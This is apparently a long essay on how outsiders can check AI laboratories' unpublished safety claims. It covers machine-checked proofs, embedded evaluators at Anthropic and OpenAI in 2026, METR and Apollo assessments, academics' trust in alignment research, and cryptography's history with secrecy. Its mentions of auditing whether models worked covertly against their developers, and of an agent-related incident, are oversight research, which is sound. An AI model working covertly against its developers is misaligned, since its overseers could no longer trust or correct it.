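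A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software for checking proofs. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a language with exact rules, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Readers have to trust that program and read the theorem and its definitions carefully, but they don't have to trust the author or know whether the author was a person. When a laboratory publishes a Lean proof by an unreleased model, readers can check it without waiting for human referees.

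Cryptographers can use a "zero-knowledge proof" to convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else about it. For example, you could convince a colour-blind critic that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colours. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he should believe you, though he still doesn't know which ball is which colour. In principle, cryptographers can use the same idea to convince someone that a theorem has a formal proof without revealing any of its steps.

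Machine-checked proof gives very strong evidence that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it doesn't show that the definitions describe what people are arguing about. In alignment, that is usually harder to establish. The logical induction theorem was correct, but critics thought it would do little to make AI safe. To prove that a model pursues the goals its makers intended, someone would first have to define that property in a formal language and get both sides to accept the definition. Nobody has done so for a system like Claude or GPT.

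### The plan of September 2026

Most of what laboratories know about the alignment of their models therefore cannot be proved, so an outsider who wants it checked needs a referee with good access. In September 2026 the laboratories offered to let referees work on their premises.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay that urged the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access comparable to an employee's. The essay followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI might cause human extinction. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), the evaluators would have desks, access badges, and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures. They could publish key findings about risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's editorial control, and could say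 what access they had not received. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he reserved Anthropic's right to redact information that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same pledge for his company that day.

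The evaluators answered within a week. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published a letter that dozens of people signed, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists its conditions:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and spaces as the company's own assessors have
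- access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators in each laboratory, with different specialities and points of view

METR was therefore helping to set the terms of work it would later do. The conditions can still be reasonable, and most of them would protect any other evaluator equally well.

Supporters of the plan argued that testing a finished model from outside misses too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, well before the final version that outside testers usually see. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that models inside the laboratories often run without the safeguards on public versions. The tests laboratories publish before a release may therefore not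 reflect how the laboratories have been using the model.

Others thought that evaluators would grow too close to the companies they evaluate. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk go to staff drinks on Fridays, make friends, and then find it hard to criticise those friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo also insisted that auditors mainly need access to people, since giving them a million documents is no better than giving them none. But evaluators who talked to employees every day would probably form the friendships he warned about.

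Another problem, summarized in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), is that the public may have only the evaluator's opinion to examine, even when a laboratory lets the evaluator see everything. The evaluator may also understand little of what it sees. Chan said that the AI tools investigators used to read the agents' records after the Hugging Face attack were "super, super unreliable".

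*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a standard for how much an evaluator should publish. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie. But she thinks they should be able to read the evidence and judge difficult scientific questions for themselves. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a competent investigation from a friendly one, and companies will find it easier to hire friendly evaluators. She also thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should spend their time producing new evidence.

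### What has happened since

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive.

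METR published the results of its largest assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. The work had begun in August, before Amodei's pledge. To find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR spent eleven weeks interviewing around 15 employees and studying internal data, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

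The public evidence includes scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capabilities index, which were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers can see from these figures that the conclusion is plausible but not secure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, but the reason is both commercial and safety-related, and readers can't tell which concern weighed more. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say which findings depended on redacted material, and it included a table of the important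 evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity matters more than the number of redactions, because it makes the conclusion depend on the referee's judgement as well as on honest reporting. Cotra thinks readers should not have to take that judgement on trust. The doubts also tend to get lost in retelling. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year before.

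On the same day, METR published a review that shows how a referee can still inform the public. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. METR had read the private version, in which, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Readers of the public version alone could not have known how close the estimate was to 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk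 of catastrophe was low, but judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms give less than the employee-level access Altman pledged. METR's first assessment, for example, covers a single training run, although that run is OpenAI's largest of its kind and METR can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

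Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers, and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. These claims about alignment are specific enough that someone could find them false. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not ask for redactions because a finding is unfavourable.

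Apollo also may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This could be a serious restriction if Chiodo is right that auditors mostly need access to people. But the agreement lets Apollo say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know that there was something to confirm. Neither of Apollo's reports had appeared by the end of November.

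### Why arguments are harder to certify than results

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Does the hidden material exist? | Is it good? | Does it bear on the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Yes, something produces the result | Yes, on the tasks shown | Only if the tasks resemble the case in dispute |
| Similar public work | Not shown | Weak evidence, from the holder's ability | Only if it is similar in the respect that critics doubt |
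| Confidential referee | Yes, if the referee is honest | As far as outsiders trust the referee's judgement | Yes, if the referee reports on this |
| Hash commitment | Yes, some text existed at that date | Not shown | Not shown until the holder reveals the text |
| Machine-checked proof | Yes | Yes, the theorem follows from its definitions | Only if the definitions fit the claim |

Most of these methods are little help in checking an informal argument, such as the one SIAI's supporters relied on in 2010. That argument concerned machines that did not exist, so there was nothing to demonstrate. Nobody could state it in Lean, and a hash would have shown only that some text existed. The remaining method is to have a referee read the argument, but referees find arguments much harder to certify than results.

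A referee who checks a result can run the program or repeat the measurement, and another referee who does the same should see the same thing. A referee who checks an argument has to judge how convincing each step is, and small differences between referees compound. If an argument depends on ten steps, a referee who thinks each one 95 percent likely, given the ones before it, will give the whole argument about a 60 percent chance of being sound. A referee who puts each step at 90 percent will give it about 35 percent. The two hardly disagree about any single step, but one would endorse the argument and the other would not. A machine-checked proof avoids this problem because each step either follows or doesn't.

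A referee may also find every stated premise reasonable but fail to think of a possibility that would defeat the conclusion. Published arguments get some protection from this because many readers with different backgrounds look for what was missed. Two or three confidential referees are a poor substitute for those readers, particularly if the insiders chose them.

The critic can improve this check by helping to choose the referee and by asking a narrower question than whether the argument is good. Goertzel, for example, already agreed that disaster was possible and wanted to know why he should think it likely. A referee could have told him whether the unpublished argument answered that question, and roughly how, without revealing the argument itself. But SIAI's supporters would have had to write it down first.

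## What these appeals do to academics' trust

An insider who says that the answer to an objection is unpublished may be right, but academics who cannot tell sound unpublished work from a bluff will trust both less. Some of that distrust is deserved if insiders often bluff. It can still harm the alignment field, because academics review papers, train new researchers and advise governments.

The surveys described here, together with some academics' own accounts, suggest that appeals to unpublished work are not the main reason for academics' distrust, though they may well add to it. The surveys cover what AI researchers worry about, whom they trust and how much they know about alignment. The best evidence would come from a study that gave academics different replies to the same objection and then measured what they thought of the field, which none of these surveys did.

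### What AI researchers have told surveys

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these surveys, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and got 4,260 usable responses, 77 percent of them from people at universities or research organisations. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. A majority thought the technology industry played too big a role in setting research priorities.

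Only about 0.6 percent of respondents said their greatest worry was a lack of transparency about how developers build and use their models, while 5 percent named hype. But this question is a poor measure of trust, because someone can distrust every laboratory and still worry more about fake news.

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies.

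Company researchers have a stake in their industry, and people who distrust companies are less likely to work for them. An insider might say that company researchers have also seen reassuring evidence that academics have not, though many of these researchers probably worked for firms that don't train frontier models and so had seen no more of the laboratories' internal results than academics had. The survey didn't include a question about secrecy, so its results can't be used to separate these explanations. Both surveys date from 2024, and opinions may have changed since.

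*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) found less hostility to the subject than one might expect. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, two-thirds from academics. Of the whole sample, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the academics agreed about as strongly as everyone else. Yet 43 percent thought these risks were generally overstated. The sample is small, and people with no interest in the subject had little reason to reply. Still, many academics seem to hold roughly Goertzel's 2010 position, that the risk deserves study but the stronger claims go too far.

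### What academics say about their doubts

Field based the survey's statements on interviews from 2022, in which Vael Gates presented around 100 AI researchers with standard arguments for existential risk. Field extracted the main objections from 42 of the transcripts and turned the top nine into statements. Most of these are about the claims themselves, such as whether AGI is too far away to worry about and whether people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. None concerns withheld evidence. This is only weak evidence against secrecy being a leading cause of doubt, because the interviewees had just heard public arguments and had no particular reason to complain about hidden ones.

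When Open Philanthropy explained its 2016 grant to MIRI, it wrote that MIRI had discussed the alignment problem in a way that often made mainstream AI researchers "more dismissive of it". It thought others were reluctant to work on the problem for fear of being associated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy was criticising undiplomatic communication and some unprofessional behaviour, not secrecy, and it did so two years before MIRI's nondisclosure policy. It gave no figures to support this impression. If the impression was right, the way one group behaves can make researchers take a whole subject less seriously, and MIRI had a poor reputation with some academics before it withheld most of its results.

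In the Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion in the same article to what people feel towards somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger has also written that unsupported claims on LessWrong lead some established researchers to conclude that its users are confident beginners.

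When effective altruists told Thorstad that their argument was too dangerous to share, he kept criticising the claim in public. But his response may not be typical, because he is a philosopher who has made a project of examining effective altruists' claims. An academic who asked once, got no answer and went back to other work would probably not have written about it.

### Openness and trust in other sciences

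In 2022 the psychologist Tom Rosman and colleagues published two studies of how the German public reacts when scientists share their data, materials and code. In a survey of 504 people and an experiment with 588, they found that openness increased trust, though the experiment's results were less consistent. They found no evidence that openness offset people's distrust of privately funded research. The same year, Hyunjin Song, David Markowitz and Samuel Taylor reported that open practices raised trust among academics as well as the public.

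These findings make it plausible that withholding evidence reduces trust, but they concern a different situation. A scientist who keeps her data private has usually still published a paper that readers can assess, while an insider who appeals to an unpublished result may have shown them nothing. Rosman's result on private funding also suggests that academics might distrust a laboratory even if it published everything.

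### How an unpublished answer could cost trust

A critic can learn from a published reply even if it doesn't convince him, because he can see which step he and the insider disagree about. If the reply is unpublished, he learns only that someone thinks he is wrong. He can't correct his objection, so he will probably repeat it, and insiders may then decide that academics don't listen. In the interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, Krueger described machine-learning researchers and people who work on existential safety as failing to understand or appreciate each other's perspectives, and unexplained replies are unlikely to help.

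Academics also need work that they can cite. If one of them drops an objection because of a hidden result, she can't explain why to a journal's referees or design her next experiment around the result. In *Publish or perish*, which urges alignment researchers to write for academic audiences, Krueger (2023) suggested, cynically by his own account, that not publishing creates a "moat" around a researcher's work, because anyone who wants to work on the same topic has to talk to that researcher. One commenter objected that newcomers only had to follow a link to the forum where the research was. That is a good answer for work on the forum, but it doesn't apply to work that nobody has posted anywhere.

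The word "unpublished" can cause misunderstanding. An insider may think a forum post settles an objection, while an academic who counts only peer-reviewed papers as published thinks nobody has published a reply. Even if she dislikes the format, she can read the post and look for mistakes, which she cannot do with an argument she has never seen.

Third, bluffing hurts honest insiders. When academics can't tell expertise from bluff, they judge each appeal by what they know of the group, so one person's bluffing lowers every insider's credibility. In the example of the 1,000 disputes, an appeal had a 0.27 probability of resting on a good argument. If insiders began citing bad arguments as often as good ones, that probability would fall to 0.20, even though the insiders with good arguments hadn't changed their behavior.

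This distrust can spread to published work. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. An academic who believes this will be more sceptical of the company's favourable papers, because she doesn't know what unfavourable results it held back.

Independent checks could limit the damage, but they seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a pilot in which one person judged all the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations. So alignment researchers are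 usually willing to say what might be wrong with their work, but academics will often find no evidence that anyone else has checked it.

Finally, critics may give up. Suppose that each of ten academics has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing a serious flaw in an argument. There is then a 65 percent chance that at least one of them notices it. If five lose interest, the chance falls to 41 percent. The insiders may not realise this loss, since a critic who has given up looks much like one who has been persuaded. Krueger reported that one of the reasons researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. People in that position would be slow to notice that their critics had left.

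Potential recruits may also stay away. The charity reviewer who struggled with MIRI's secrecy in 2018 worried that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive to recruits.

### How cryptographers have lived with secrecy

Academics in some fields have long worked alongside classified research. In the 1970s the US government adopted an IBM cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), after the National Security Agency (NSA) advised on its design. The designers did not explain how they chose some of its components, and academics suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in them. Some also objected that the key was too short.

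Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attacking ciphers and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith of IBM explained why in 1994. The designers had known about the method since 1974 and, after discussions with the NSA, had kept it secret. Their unpublished reasoning was sound, but the critics were right that the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

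Academics kept studying DES while the reasons for its design were secret, because the cipher itself was public and anyone could attack it. Critics of alignment claims are in a similar position when they can use the model in dispute, but in a much worse one when only the laboratory has it.

The NSA later lost much of its credibility. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that a random-number generator the agency had promoted could contain a back door, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that it did. When the agency proposed two new ciphers for an international standard, experts from several countries objected, partly because of this history and partly because they thought it had explained its design choices poorly. The standards committee dropped the ciphers in 2018. Cryptographers had put up with secrecy for decades, but became much less tolerant of it once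 they had reason to think the NSA had deceived them.

AI researchers may be similarly tolerant. In an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, a strong majority thought institutions should assess the potential harms of research before publishing it. People who support such reviews presumably accept that some work will stay private.

### Other reasons for distrust

The recent growth of academic interest in safety research gives no support to the idea that secrecy is the main cause of academics' distrust. According to Transformer, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022. If secrecy mattered most, one would expect academics to have become more dismissive since then, but safety research has gained ground in computer science departments, and Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic". Academics can be interested in the field without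 trusting it, however, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, may have drawn in more of them than secrecy put off.

Unfamiliar language may matter more. In Field's survey, 70 percent of academics had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Thirty percent had at most heard of the alignment problem itself. The respondents who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned. Ignorance may cause the lack of concern, or people who think the subject silly may not bother to read about it. Presentation seems to make some difference, since the machine-learning researchers Gates interviewed preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing.

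Some academics object to the field's money and social ties. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a movement that depends on a few wealthy donors, shares much of its research without formal peer review and has close ties to the companies whose products it worries about. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that how the field recruits people and how it produces knowledge reinforce each other, through forums, forecasts, research papers and prizes. Publishing a hidden argument would do little to satisfy someone with these concerns, even if it were peer reviewed. The founders of a planned alignment journal, for example, wrote in *An Alignment Journal* that philanthropists would pay for it and would naturally influence how it developed.

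Others find the claims implausible. Among O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, 10 percent of those who did not think AGI was inevitable named hype as their main worry, compared with 2 percent of those who did. Someone who thinks AGI may never arrive will probably doubt even a published argument about its dangers.

These causes can also work together. An academic might accept "we can't publish that yet" from a university colleague but take the same words from a company as an excuse. In that case, secrecy does harm mainly where trust is already low. Researchers who survey academics about one cause at a time would miss this.

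### A study that could separate the causes

An experiment could vary the causes independently. Researchers would recruit academics who work on machine learning but not on alignment, and give each of them a short account of a dispute containing a claim, an academic's objection and an insider's response. They would choose at random:

- whether the insider gives no answer, cites a published paper, cites an unpublished result, or cites an unpublished result that an independent referee has checked
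- whether the insider works for a university or an AI company
- whether the account uses plain language or alignment jargon
- whether the claim is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or that it almost certainly will

Participants would then rate the insider, the claim, and alignment researchers who had no part in the dispute. The last rating would show whether one person's appeal harms the rest of the field. The experimenters could also offer to send further reading and count how many participants accept, since their behavior may differ from the trust they report.

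If withholding evidence itself reduces trust, ratings should be lower when someone cites an unpublished result than when they cite a published paper, regardless of the employer, wording or claim. If citing an unpublished result leads to lower ratings than giving no answer, insiders who can't show their evidence would do better not to mention it. If ratings recover when a referee has checked the result, that would suggest that confidential review protects trust as well as accuracy.

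The study would need to be large, but not impossibly so. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in trust from 50 to 40 percent, the researchers would need to show each kind of answer to about 385 people, or 1,540 in all. O'Donovan and colleagues invited nearly 100,000 people and got usable responses from about 4 percent of them. At that rate, the researchers would need to send about 36,000 invitations. Testing whether an appeal lowers trust more when it comes from a company would take about four times as many participants, assuming the difference is also 10 percentage points.

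People's reactions to one invented dispute may not match their views after years of real ones. Comparing critics who received published and unpublished answers in real disputes would not resolve this either, because insiders may appeal to hidden work mostly when an objection is hard to answer or the critic is already hostile. A laboratory could avoid this problem by showing an unpublished result, in confidence, to a randomly chosen half of its critics. A year later, researchers could compare how much each group trusted the laboratory and whether they were still criticising it.
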